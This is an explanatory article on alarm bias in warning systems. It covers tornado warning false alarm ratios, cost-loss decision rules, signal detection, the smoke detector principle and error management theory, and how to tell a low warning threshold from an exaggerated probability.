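# Alarm bias in threat assessment and warning systems: why false alarms are tolerated

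## What counts as a false alarm, and what counts as over-warning

A warning system watches for a hazard, such as a storm, an attack or an epidemic, and alerts people when the signs look strong enough. It can make two kinds of mistake: false alarms, which are warnings with no event after them, and missed events, which occur without a warning. False alarms are often much more common. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey study of residents of the southeastern United States, reports that on average 75% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms.

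Three in four of the National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, and the agency's official goal is not much lower. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives that goal as no more than 71%. The people who use the warnings seem to accept false alarms, at least up to a point. When the agency explained why it was missing its target for the 2005 fiscal year, it cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" if they brought better accuracy and more time between the warning and the tornado.

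The 75% figure alone doesn't show whether the warning system is at fault, because it leaves out the tornadoes that came without a warning and the days when forecasters correctly issued none.

### The two-by-two table

An imaginary forecaster watches one district through 250 stormy afternoons. Tornadoes strike on 10 of them. She warns on 32 afternoons, and a tornado strikes on 8 of those.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
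|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 (hits) | 24 (false alarms) | 32 |
| **No warning** | 2 (missed events) | 216 (correct silences) | 218 |
| **Total** | 10 | 240 | 250 |

Meteorologists compute a long list of scores from such tables. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference guide to checking forecasts against outcomes, defines more than ten, of which three matter most for false alarms:

- The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster warned of: 8 out of 10, or 80%. Weather services call it the probability of detection.
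- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out false: 24 out of 32, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which she gave a warning: 24 out of 240, or 10%.

The ratio and the rate both use the same 24 false alarms, but the ratio is their share of all the forecaster's warnings and the rate is their share of all tornado-free afternoons. Three in four of her warnings are false, yet she issues no warning on nine out of ten tornado-free afternoons.

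The terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" are nearly identical, and writers often swap them. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, gave 0.76 as the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003, when they meant the ratio. They corrected the mistake in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), and reported that 10 of 26 articles that used the terms in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007 departed from the accepted definitions. The National Weather Service called its 75% goal for fiscal year 2006 a "False Alarm Ratio" in *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) and a "False Alarm Rate" in *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures*. The confusion matters because anyone who mistakes a ratio of 75% for a rate will think the forecaster warned on 180 of the 240 tornado-free afternoons,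 when she warned on 24. The term "hit rate" can also mislead. *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), a US government page, uses it for the share of all forecasts that came true.

Sorting real warnings into the four boxes also takes some judgement. The National Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado follows it, but as Bewley and colleagues explain, it calculates its hit rate from one-minute segments of each tornado's track, so a single tornado can count as half a hit. JWGFVR describes a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region. The storms arrive, but not in the spots the model predicted, so the forecast does poorly on most standard scores even though it would have been very useful to a forecaster. Members of the public also vary widely in what they take a false alarm to be, according to Brenda Mackie's *False Alarms and Near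 Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre. Some confuse it with a near miss, which Mackie defines as an event without a warning that could have caused harm but did not.

### Why a high false alarm ratio proves little

The share of forecasts that came true is a poor substitute for these measures, because a forecaster who never warns can score higher than one who does. The forecaster in the table was right 224 times out of 250, or about 90%. A colleague who never warned of anything would be right 240 times out of 250, or 96%, but would miss every tornado.

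Critics noticed this problem in 1884, at the start of systematic forecast checking. Ebert and Milne (2021), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification*, describe the case of John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. He published 2,803 forecasts of tornado or no tornado for that spring, and over 96% of them were right. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 tornadoes. A critic named Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always predicted "no tornado". Yet Finley's forecasts showed real skill, even with a false alarm ratio of 72%, which is close to that of his successors today. Someone who scattered 100 tornado predictions at random over the same occasions could have expected fewer than two to come true, and Finley got 28, about fifteen times as many.

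The reason is mostly the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the occasions considered. In the imaginary district it is 10 afternoons in 250, or 4%; in Finley's record it was a little under 2%. Suppose the same forecaster moves to a district where tornadoes strike on 100 afternoons in 250, and her hit rate stays at 80% and her false alarm rate at 10%. She now scores 80 hits and only 15 false alarms, so her false alarm ratio drops from 75% to about 16%, even though she is no better at reading storms. When events are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless days produces more false alarms than there are events.

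A forecaster can also have a high false alarm ratio when the odds she states are accurate. Forecasts are calibrated, or "reliable" in weather services' terms, when the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the forecaster put the chance of a tornado at 25% on each of the 32 afternoons when she warned, she was exactly calibrated, since tornadoes came on 8 of them. Three in four of her warnings were false, as her stated odds implied. Skill requires more than calibration, however. A forecaster who said "4%" every afternoon, whatever the sky looked like, would be calibrated too, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to take shelter.

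### Three things that pass for over-warning

People who complain that a service "over-warns" can mean quite different things. In the simplest sense, the service issues more warnings than there are events. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, uses the term this way and notes that a ratio of one warning per event is usually considered optimal. By this standard, the forecaster in the table over-warns heavily, with 32 warnings for 10 tornadoes. But when the two numbers match, there are as many false alarms as missed events, which seems desirable only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. Most people think they are not when the hazard is severe. Ebert and Milne quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who observed that forecasters of rare and severe events generally predict more of them than occur, because a missed event is widely thought to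 be the more serious error.

A more useful definition of over-warning is warning more often or more strongly than is justified by the evidence and by what the people being protected stand to lose. Under that definition, a low warning threshold, an exaggerated probability and an exaggerated message need separate treatment, even though they look alike.

Suppose the forecaster looks at the radar and privately believes there is a 10% chance of a tornado. Suppose too that she is right, so that tornadoes come on ten out of a hundred such afternoons.

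A forecaster whose warnings usually fail may have a warning threshold of 10%, meaning that she warns whenever the probability of the event is at least that high. Her bulletin puts the chance at one in ten and advises people to take shelter. Nine in ten of these warnings fail, but her probabilities are accurate because the event happens as often as she said it would.

Or she may publish a figure of 40%. Her warnings then look better founded than they are, and only someone who keeps a tally will notice that a hundred of them were followed by ten tornadoes instead of forty. This can happen without lying, since a colleague who misread the radar and believed the chance was 40% would publish the same figure and build up the same record.

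Or she may leave the figure at 10% in the technical forecast and tell the public that a violent tornado is about to hit the town. An auditor who checks her probabilities will find nothing wrong with them, because the exaggeration is in her words. She can exaggerate how bad the event will be as well as how likely it is. Strong language alone does not make a warning exaggerated, though. As Hurricane Sandy approached the northeastern United States in 2012, the National Weather Service told residents who thought the storm "over-hyped" to "err on the side of caution". The storm killed 285 people in seven countries, by Mackie's account. Whether a message is exaggerated depends on how it compares with the evidence at the time.

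All three versions of the forecaster have a false alarm ratio of 90%. A resident who hears the siren but sees no probability or bulletin cannot tell them apart.

They go wrong in different ways, if at all. JWGFVR sets out Murphy's three senses in which a forecast can be good: consistency, or agreement with the forecaster's own best judgement; quality, or agreement with what happens; and value, or usefulness to someone making a decision. Telling the town that a tornado is about to hit fails on consistency, because she does not believe it. Publishing 40% fails on quality, whether she believes it or not. Both are errors of fact, because the weather does not bear out what she claimed about it.

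A threshold of 10% is a decision about when to act, not a claim about the weather, so whether it is right depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed events. It may be high enough if taking shelter means ten minutes in a basement, but far too low if it means moving patients out of a hospital. JWGFVR makes the same allowance for fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious that deliberately forecasting fog too often can make sense despite the many false alarms. The National Weather Service has repeated this passage in its own instructions to staff.

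Changing the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. If the forecaster in the table warned only on the 12 most threatening afternoons, and tornadoes came on 6 of them, her false alarm ratio would fall from 75% to 50%, but her missed events would rise from 2 to 4. Her understanding of storms would not have changed. Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) relies on this distinction between the quality of a warning system and the threshold at which it issues warnings, and cautions against reading any one measure by itself.

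When a service can only answer yes or no, a forecaster who says "fog" at a probability of 10% has a low threshold, but she also seems to be asserting that there will be fog. Whether she has misled anyone depends on what her listeners take the word to mean. Airlines that know her practice will take it to mean "fog is likely enough to plan for", which is true. Mackie holds that a danger's failure to appear no more falsifies a properly constructed warning than a house's failure to burn falsifies fire insurance. The comparison works only if people understand the warning as a statement of risk, because a danger that fails to appear does count against a prediction that it would.

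Alarm bias is a systematic tendency to over-warn. A forecaster who overstates the danger on some days and understates it as often on others is unreliable but not biased towards alarm. The bias can enter through the threshold, the probability or the message. A threshold is justified by how much false alarms and missed events would harm the people being warned, so a forecaster who warns at 2% mainly to protect her own career has an alarm bias even if every probability she publishes is accurate.

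### The boy who cried wolf

The fable of the shepherd boy is a poor fit for most false alarms, though discussions of them nearly always cite it. In Aesop's *The Shepherd's Boy and the Wolf*, the boy thinks it "great fun to hoax the villagers" and laughs when they come running. In another version, *The Boy Who Cried 'Wolf'*, he is lonely. In neither has he seen anything that looks like a wolf. When a real one comes, the villagers ignore him and he loses his sheep. The moral is that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth.

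That older reading is about lying. The modern phrase "to cry wolf" has drifted towards a second reading, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms, whatever the motive behind them. Barnes and colleagues, among others, have questioned this claim about public behaviour. The second reading also fails to distinguish honest warners from hoaxers.

An honest shepherd on the same hill shouts whenever he sees a grey shape at the edge of the trees, and one time in ten it is a wolf. The villagers climb the hill for nothing the other nine times, and they might well have the same complaint about him as about the boy. But his shouts are informative, because a wolf is much more likely after a shout than on an ordinary evening, while the boy's hoaxes depend only on how bored he is. The honest shepherd is still at fault for exaggerating if he shouts "Wolf!" when he thinks there is only a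 one in ten chance of a wolf, unless he and the village have agreed beforehand that the word means "come and look".

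## When it is right to accept many false alarms

Whether the villagers should climb the hill for a one-in-ten chance of a wolf depends on what they give up to make the climb and how many sheep they could lose. Meteorologists have a rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces back to Ångström in 1922. Since Allan Murphy's studies of 1966 and 1977, researchers have used the rule to judge what weather forecasts are worth (Stephenson, 2025, *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*).

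### The cost-loss rule

A fruit grower hears that there may be a frost tonight. Covering her trees costs C, whether or not the frost comes. If she leaves them bare and the frost comes, she loses L. We assume for now that the covers work perfectly, and call the probability of frost p.

If she covers the trees, she pays C. If she leaves them bare, she pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to p × L on average. Covering is therefore cheaper on average when C < p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

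p > C/L

Under this rule, the grower's warning threshold is C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example where C is one tenth of L, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. On nights when the probability is just above 10%, no frost will come about nine times in ten, but the grower is still right to cover her trees every time.

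The ratio depends on the user, so people who receive the same forecast can need different thresholds. A neighbour with hardier trees has a smaller L and should wait for a higher probability before acting. A siren that sounds at one fixed probability will go off too often for some listeners and not often enough for others. Publishing the probability lets each of them apply their own ratio.

The threshold drops quickly as a miss becomes more costly than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs the grower L, but she would have spent C on covers if she had been warned, so a miss leaves her worse off than a hit by L − C. If a miss is z times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + z), which is 50% when the two errors are equally costly, 20% when z is 4, and 5% when z is 19. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that going from no difference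 in costs to a small one often changes behaviour more than going from a small difference to a huge one. It can therefore be right for most warnings to be false even when the hazard is well short of a catastrophe.

### Signal and noise

The grower starts from a probability, but a radar or smoke sensor produces only a reading, which somebody has to turn into a decision. Signal detection theory deals with this step. It developed in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. The standard account is a 1966 book by Green and Swets.

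The theory supposes that readings tend to be higher before an event than on ordinary days, but that they vary on both kinds of day. Plotted as two bell curves, the readings overlap, and a reading in the overlap could come from either kind of day. Wherever the forecaster sets the threshold for a warning, some ordinary days will fall above it and some days before an event will fall below it. Moving the threshold can therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

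To find the best place for the line, the forecaster needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given reading is on an event day than on an ordinary day. She also needs the base rate, s. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event after the reading are the odds before it, s/(1 − s), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Written in odds, the cost-loss rule is p/(1 − p) > C/(L − C). Putting the two together, she should warn when

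likelihood ratio > (1 − s)/s × C/(L − C)

The first term on the right is the number of ordinary days per event day, and the second is the loss from a false alarm divided by the extra loss from a miss. An alarm therefore needs stronger evidence when events are rare, and weaker evidence when misses do more harm. Stephenson reaches the same expression by finding the combination of hit rate and false alarm rate that minimizes the average loss.

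A likelihood ratio is easy to mistake for a probability. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who knows that 99% of terrorists, and 20% of peaceable travellers, dress in a certain way. He searches everyone who dresses that way because the clothing is about five times as common among terrorists. But even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, which McKay and Efferson call a radical overestimate, a passenger dressed that way would probably be innocent. The guard has left out the base rate, although a quick search may still be worthwhile at a low probability.

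### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an event occurs on 1 day in 100. Protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if the event occurs. Each morning an instrument gives a reading, which averages 0 on ordinary days and 2 on event days, with a standard deviation of 1 on both.

1. The cost-loss ratio is 1/20, so the warning threshold is a probability of 5%.
2. There are 99 ordinary days for each event day, and C/(L − C) is 1/19. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed 99/19, or about 5.2.
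3. For these two curves, the likelihood ratio at a reading x is e^(2x − 2). Setting that equal to 5.2 and taking logarithms gives 2x − 2 = 1.65, so the forecaster should warn when the reading is above about 1.825.
4. On event days, 56.9% of readings are above 1.825. On ordinary days, 3.4% are.
5. Over 10,000 days there are 100 events, of which she catches 57 and misses 43. On the 9,900 ordinary days she gives about 337 false alarms.

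She issues 394 warnings, and some 86% of them are false. Protection on those days costs 394, and the 43 missed events cost 860, for a total of about 1,255 before rounding. Without any warnings the 100 events would have cost 2,000. Other thresholds, worked out in the same way, do worse:

| Warning threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
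| Always warn | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 95% | 1,972 |
| 2% | 74 | 26 | 874 | 92% | 1,465 |
| **5%** | **57** | **43** | **337** | **86%** | **1,255** |
| 10% | 42 | 58 | 138 | 77% | 1,338 |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 5 | 33% | 1,820 |
| Never warn | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 2,000 |

A forecaster who warned only when an event was more likely than not would miss 90 events out of 100 and save the public very little, even though two in three of her warnings would be correct, the highest share in the table. A threshold of 1% catches 84 events, but false alarms use up nearly all the savings, so there can be too many false alarms even when it is right to accept many. Smaller errors in setting the threshold matter less. Doubling it from the best value of 5% to 10% raises the total cost by about 7%.

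With the best threshold, the system still misses 43% of events, and 86% of its warnings are false. Only a better instrument would reduce both kinds of error. If the two curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the best threshold would give 83 hits, 17 misses and about 200 false alarms. The total loss would be roughly 625, and seven in ten warnings would still be false.

### The smoke detector principle

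Household smoke alarms go off for burnt toast because their makers prefer false alarms to a missed fire. Randolph Nesse, who works on evolution and medicine at Arizona State University, applied the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as vomiting, coughing, pain and anxiety, and called it the smoke detector principle. These defences tend to do little harm compared with the dangers they guard against, so a well-adjusted body should often trigger them when there is no threat.

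In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. It would lose 100 calories by running away and 10,000 in a lion attack. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its responses will be false alarms but still normal.

The 99% figure is too high for the animal's responses as a whole. It is right for noises that put the chance of a lion at exactly 1%, but the animal also runs from louder noises, which are more often lions. In the worked example, 95% of warnings are false on days when the probability is exactly 5%, but 86% are false across all days with a warning. Nesse had put the point more carefully in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), where fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack means a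 loss of 300,000. There, 999 flights in 1,000 are false alarms "at this response threshold". Either way, false alarms greatly outnumber real dangers. Nesse recalls on his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

Nesse uses the smoke detector principle to explain why doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever without doing harm. Most of the time, the defence is stronger than the patient needs. Occasionally the patient needs its full strength, and Nesse's example is codeine, which can suppress a cough and let pneumonia develop. A doctor who had seen only the harmless cases might conclude that coughing is useless.

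The principle explains why a good system gives many false alarms, but a badly adjusted one can give many too, so false alarms alone don't show that a system is good. Nesse assumes that natural selection has brought the body's defences somewhere near their best settings. He says he has to assume this because biologists have little data on how each defence is regulated. Natural selection hasn't adjusted human warning services, so someone has to estimate the losses from false alarms and missed threats and check the alarm threshold against them.

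### Does caution need a biased belief?

Error management theory extends the argument from bodily defences to beliefs. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed it in 2000 and set it out again in *Biases in Social Judgment: Design Flaws or Design Features?* (2003), where they argue that many such biases are features. If one kind of error was regularly more harmful than the other during human evolution, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful error.

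In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) collect examples of biases towards the less harmful mistake. In John Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, listeners judged sounds of rising volume to be closer than equally distant sounds of falling volume. This mistake makes listeners prepare too early for something approaching, which is better than preparing too late. The theory can also predict too much doubt. Haselton and Nettle argue that a woman choosing a partner should demand strong evidence of his commitment, because wrongly believing in it could leave her to raise a child alone.

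Haselton and Nettle's main illustration is a person who sees something that might be a snake. They suppose that there are nine sticks for every snake, and that the loss is 1 unit for stepping away from a stick and 50 for ignoring a snake. On those figures, the person should treat the object as a snake even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times as well as a snake. They describe this as a stick being over five times more likely, but that leaves out the base rate, as in the airport guard example. Since sticks are nine times as common to begin with, the person should step away even when the object is about fifty times as likely to be a stick, which is a more cautious policy than their description suggests.

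McKay and Efferson agree that the person should step away, but argue that she doesn't need to believe anything false to do so. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", and McKay and Efferson reply that this conflates acting as if something were true with believing it. They give the example of George Clooney in a bar. Suppose that 2% of women would welcome his advances, that he knows this exactly, and that he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap that a 1% chance is enough for him. He will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time, even though he doesn't overestimate his charms. Ordinary expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, already predicts this.

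McKay and Efferson make the same point about approaching sounds. The best estimate of when an object will arrive is an accurate one, and someone who has it can still choose to jump early. A biased estimate is useful only if something prevents an accurate one. If the brain is bound to get the arrival time wrong, it is better to err early. They conclude that error management theory needs the extra assumption that something prevents accurate estimates, which its published versions had left out.

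The theory's defenders have since tried to supply the missing constraint. Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues (2013) argue in *The evolution of error* that people can rarely keep track of the probabilities and consequences they would need to know, and that working through them takes time and effort. A built-in exaggeration may be faster and require less effort. It may also have been easier to evolve, since natural selection modifies existing brains and can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, also allow that a bias in thinking can be optimal. These are reasonable accounts of how a false belief could be beneficial, but the evidence on whether people actually hold such beliefs is mixed.

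The best evidence for distorted belief comes from cases where two groups see the same thing and judge it differently. In a 1982 study that McKay and Efferson discuss, Antonia Abbey had hidden observers watch a man and a woman talking. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did, so at least one group seems to have misread her. McKay and Efferson add that the two groups might have arrived with different expectations, each justified by past experience. Anneli Jefferson argues that error management theory is a poor fit for the data on unrealistic optimism.

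Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), tried to separate the effects of costs and beliefs in the laboratory. Their subjects guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that red had a one-in-three chance, and each received a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both kinds of mistake cost 6 Swiss francs. In others, wrongly guessing blue cost 12. The unequal costs shifted people's choices towards the cheaper error, as the cost-loss rule predicts. Some sessions also described the red payoffs as rewards and punishments from an unseen "we", to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to detect hidden agents, but this had no detectable effect. The wording may have been too weak to trigger the tendency, so the result is only weak evidence against evolved biases in general. But the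 experiment does show that costs can make people err on the side of caution without a cognitive bias.

The objection is stronger for a warning service than for an animal. A meteorologist has records, computers and usually some time, so the constraints that might justify bias in a brain mostly don't apply to her. If she exaggerated her probabilities, she would also count the cost of a miss twice, because the formula already sets a lower threshold when the stakes are high. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example multiplies every probability by 2.5 to be safe, then applies the correct threshold of 5%. She will warn whenever the true probability reaches 2%, which raises the total cost in the table from 1,255 to 1,465. Anyone who applies their own cost-loss ratio to her published probabilities will also act at too low a true probability.

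### Where the rule needs adjusting

The simple rule assumes that protection works perfectly, that each decision is independent of the others, and that only the average loss matters. These assumptions often fail for real hazards, and not all of the corrections lead to more warnings.

If protection only partly works, L should be the loss it prevents, not the whole loss the event causes. Nesse builds this into his rule by comparing the cost of a defence with the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it. Suppose that protection in the worked example saves only 10 of the 20 units. The best threshold then rises from 5% to 10%. Continuing to warn at 5% would give a total cost of about 1,824, including the damage that gets through, while moving to 10% would reduce it to 1,759. If protection saved less than the 1 unit it costs, no warning would be worth acting on, however severe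 the event. The rule therefore depends as much on whether anything can be done about a disaster as on how bad it would be, which people who argue for a low threshold often stress.

The downsides of protection can also accumulate over repeated decisions, so looking at a single decision can miss them. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that burns one unit of energy in every period and gains two by foraging. It starves if its reserves reach zero, dies if it forages while a predator is near, and breeds once it has stored ten units. Hiding keeps it safe for the moment but uses up a unit, which it then has to replace by foraging in the same dangerous place.

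In the model, the animal should be slower to flee where predators are common, the opposite of what standard signal detection theory predicts. As the chance of a predator in each period rises from 5% to 20%, the animal does best to wait for stronger signs of danger, because fleeing and hiding every time would use up too much of its reserves. The reversal occurs only if hiding drains those reserves and the danger lasts. An animal that expects the predators to leave soon can hide until they do.

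A port that shuts for every storm in a long season may be in a similar position. It loses a day's trade the first time it closes, but by the tenth closure it may also be losing customers. C should include such effects, along with any credibility the service loses through false alarms, since that makes later warnings less useful. It should exclude the blame that the warner hopes to avoid, because only the warner bears it.

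Rarity also makes warnings harder to justify. Suppose the event in the worked example occurred on 1 day in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, with the same instrument and costs. The probability threshold would still be 5%, but the likelihood ratio needed to reach it would rise from about 5 to over 500. Over a million days, the best policy would catch about 2 of the 100 events, raise about 18 false alarms, and save less than 1% of the loss. Stephenson proves more generally that, for vanishingly rare events, a system can reduce average losses only if it warns much less often than the events occur. The high number of false alarms that is right for a moderately rare hazard is therefore right for a very rare one only if the loss is larger or the signal is clearer.

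But minimising average cost can be the wrong goal. A lecturer in the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warns that a client who follows the cost-loss ratio may ignore a small chance of catastrophe and be ruined when it happens. If ruin is worse for the client than the sum of money suggests, then L is too low. A farmer for whom a 20-unit loss would mean losing the farm might reasonably count it as 100 and act at a probability of 1% instead of 5%.

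Stephenson considers a related case, a user who can bear an average month but not a terrible one. In his example, the hazard has a 1-in-30 chance of occurring each day, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% minimizes the average monthly loss, but to keep losses in a very bad month as low as possible, the user should accept a rate of 23%. By his formula for the forecasting system, this raises the hit rate from about 48% to 75%. The extra false alarms are like insurance, which people buy even though it costs more on average than it pays back.

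Uncertainty about the size of the loss usually lowers the warning threshold as well. If protection uses 1 unit of resources and the event is equally likely to destroy 10 or 100 units, the average loss is 55 units and the threshold is about 1.8%. Someone who planned only for the smaller loss would wait until the probability reached 10%. A small chance of an extremely large loss can account for most of the average, so two people who agree on an event's probability and its most likely effect may still disagree widely about when to warn.

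This reasoning breaks down if the loss L is infinite. The threshold C/L shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with an infinite L, any chance of harm would justify any finite cost. Nesse calls the smoke detector principle "a biological version of Pascal's Wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the right bet at any odds. The animal that runs from the lion avoids this problem because its possible loss, one life, is finite. Someone who treats the loss as infinite cannot rank two such hazards, since each would justify spending everything. They also cannot choose between two opposite precautions if each has some tiny chance of preventing the disaster.

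Stephenson avoids the problem by assuming that losses have a finite upper limit. But if a finite loss is 100,000 times the cost of protection, the threshold for warning is a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a warner has to distinguish that from 1 in a million. Checking such estimates against outcomes would take hundreds of thousands of comparable cases. Most hazards on that scale have no such record, so the decision to warn rests on a probability that nobody has been able to test.

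## How to tell a low threshold from an exaggerated probability

When a warner does have a record, critics usually start with the false alarm ratio. A service that is wrong six times out of seven isn't necessarily exaggerating, because the ratio is an average over all its warnings, while the warning threshold depends only on those issued at the lowest probability.

### The average warning and the least certain one

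In the worked example, the forecaster warned whenever the chance of an event reached 5%. Of her 394 warnings, 57 (about 14%) came true. That rate is well above the threshold because on many days the instrument gave a clearer reading than she needed to issue a warning. She gave 214 of the warnings at probabilities between 5% and 10%, and about 7% of those came true. About 23% of the other 180 came true.

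The same false alarm ratio can therefore come from very different thresholds. Suppose a second forecaster has the sharper instrument from the worked example. With a threshold of 5%, about seven in ten of her warnings would be false. If she lowered the threshold to about 1.3%, her false alarm ratio would rise to 86%, the same as the first forecaster's. Given the costs in the example, the first forecaster's threshold is exactly right, but the second's threshold of 1.3% is much too low. Her total cost would be about 800, when it could have been 625.

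Economists who study discrimination call this problem infra-marginality. They often use an "outcome test", which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces to Gary Becker. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, economists using the test infer that the bank held minority borrowers to a stricter standard. But repayment rates can also differ because one group contains more very safe borrowers, even when the bank applies the same cut-off to everyone. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) gives the example of an imaginary employer who always uses the same hiring rule, yet the average performance of the people hired changes with the mix of candidates.

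*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) proposes a "threshold test", which estimates the cut-off and the spread of risks together. Its analysis of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina showed that the simpler outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Comparing the false alarm ratios of two warning services is also an outcome test and has the same weakness.

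### Tests that do discriminate

Suppose two forecasters use the same instrument. One publishes accurate probabilities and warns at 2%. The other multiplies each of those probabilities by 2.5 and warns at 5%. They warn on the same days, so their hits, missed events and false alarms are identical.

| How often the event follows | Forecaster states | Colleague states | Do they warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
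| 1% | 1% | 2.5% | No |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | Yes |
| 4% | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | Yes |

A calibration curve distinguishes a low threshold from an exaggerated probability. An auditor groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event occurred in each group. The forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the stated probability equals the observed frequency. Her colleague's points lie below it, because the event occurs only 4% of the time when he says 10%. The curve doesn't show whether he exaggerates deliberately or believes his own figures.

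Calibration curves need a lot of data when probabilities are low. If a forecaster says "5%" on 100 days, an auditor should expect about five events. Two events would suggest a true rate of 2%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two or fewer about 12% of the time. If the 2% rate held over 1,000 such days, the auditor would see about 20 events instead of the expected 50, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the difference.

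A second plot, with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate on the horizontal, separates a low threshold from a lack of skill. In the worked example, a threshold of 10% gives a hit rate of 42% and a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Lowering it to 5% gives 57% and 3.4%, and lowering it to 2% gives 74% and 8.8%. These points all lie on one curve because the instrument is the same. The sharper instrument lies on a higher curve, with a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 2% at the 5% threshold. If a service's false alarms go up one year, the plot shows whether the service has moved along its old curve, and so gained some hits, or dropped to a lower one. Exaggeration does not show on the plot, however, because the forecaster and her colleague occupy the same point.

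The third test uses the cost-loss rule in reverse, to work out from past warnings how the warner weighs missed events against false alarms. If a share p of the least certain warnings come true, the warner is acting as if a missed event were (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, which is 19 times for p = 5% and 49 times for 2%. The auditor can then ask whether a missed event is that much worse for the people who depend on the warnings.

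The estimate is often rough because it uses only the weakest warnings in the record. In the worked example, 214 warnings gave a probability between 5% and 10%, and 15 of them came true. Collecting them took 10,000 days, or 27 years, of daily forecasts. Even so, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%, which implies a cost ratio anywhere from 24 to 8. A narrower band would come closer to the threshold but would contain fewer warnings.

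This test also fails to separate how bad a forecaster thinks a missed event would be from how likely he thinks the event is. The colleague thinks he is warning at 5%, which is right if a missed event is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who looks at outcomes will find that his weakest warnings come true 2% of the time and conclude that he treats a missed event as 49 times as bad. The auditor can tell only from the colleague's stated probabilities that he has misjudged the odds rather than the stakes.

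### When the forecast is an amount

Many warnings give an amount instead of a probability, such as the height a river will reach. These forecasts can also shift when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Christoffersen and Diebold calculated the size of this shift in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997), building on a 1969 paper by Clive Granger.

Suppose that each centimetre by which the forecast is too low costs a, and each centimetre by which it is too high costs b. Let F(f) be the probability that the river stays at or below the forecast f. Raising the forecast by a centimetre adds a cost of b if the river stays below it, and saves a if the river goes above it. The forecaster should keep raising it until the two balance, when b × F(f) = a × (1 − F(f)). Rearranging gives

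F(f) = a/(a + b)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, meaning a level that the river has a chosen chance of staying below. It is the median only when a and b are equal. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the forecast is

f = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose the river will most likely crest at 4 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and a forecast that is too low does nine times as much harm per centimetre as one that is too high. Then a/(a + b) is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the best forecast is 4 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 4.64 metres. The river will stay below that level nine times in ten. The forecasts will be too high by 64 centimetres on average, even though the forecaster has the river's probabilities right.

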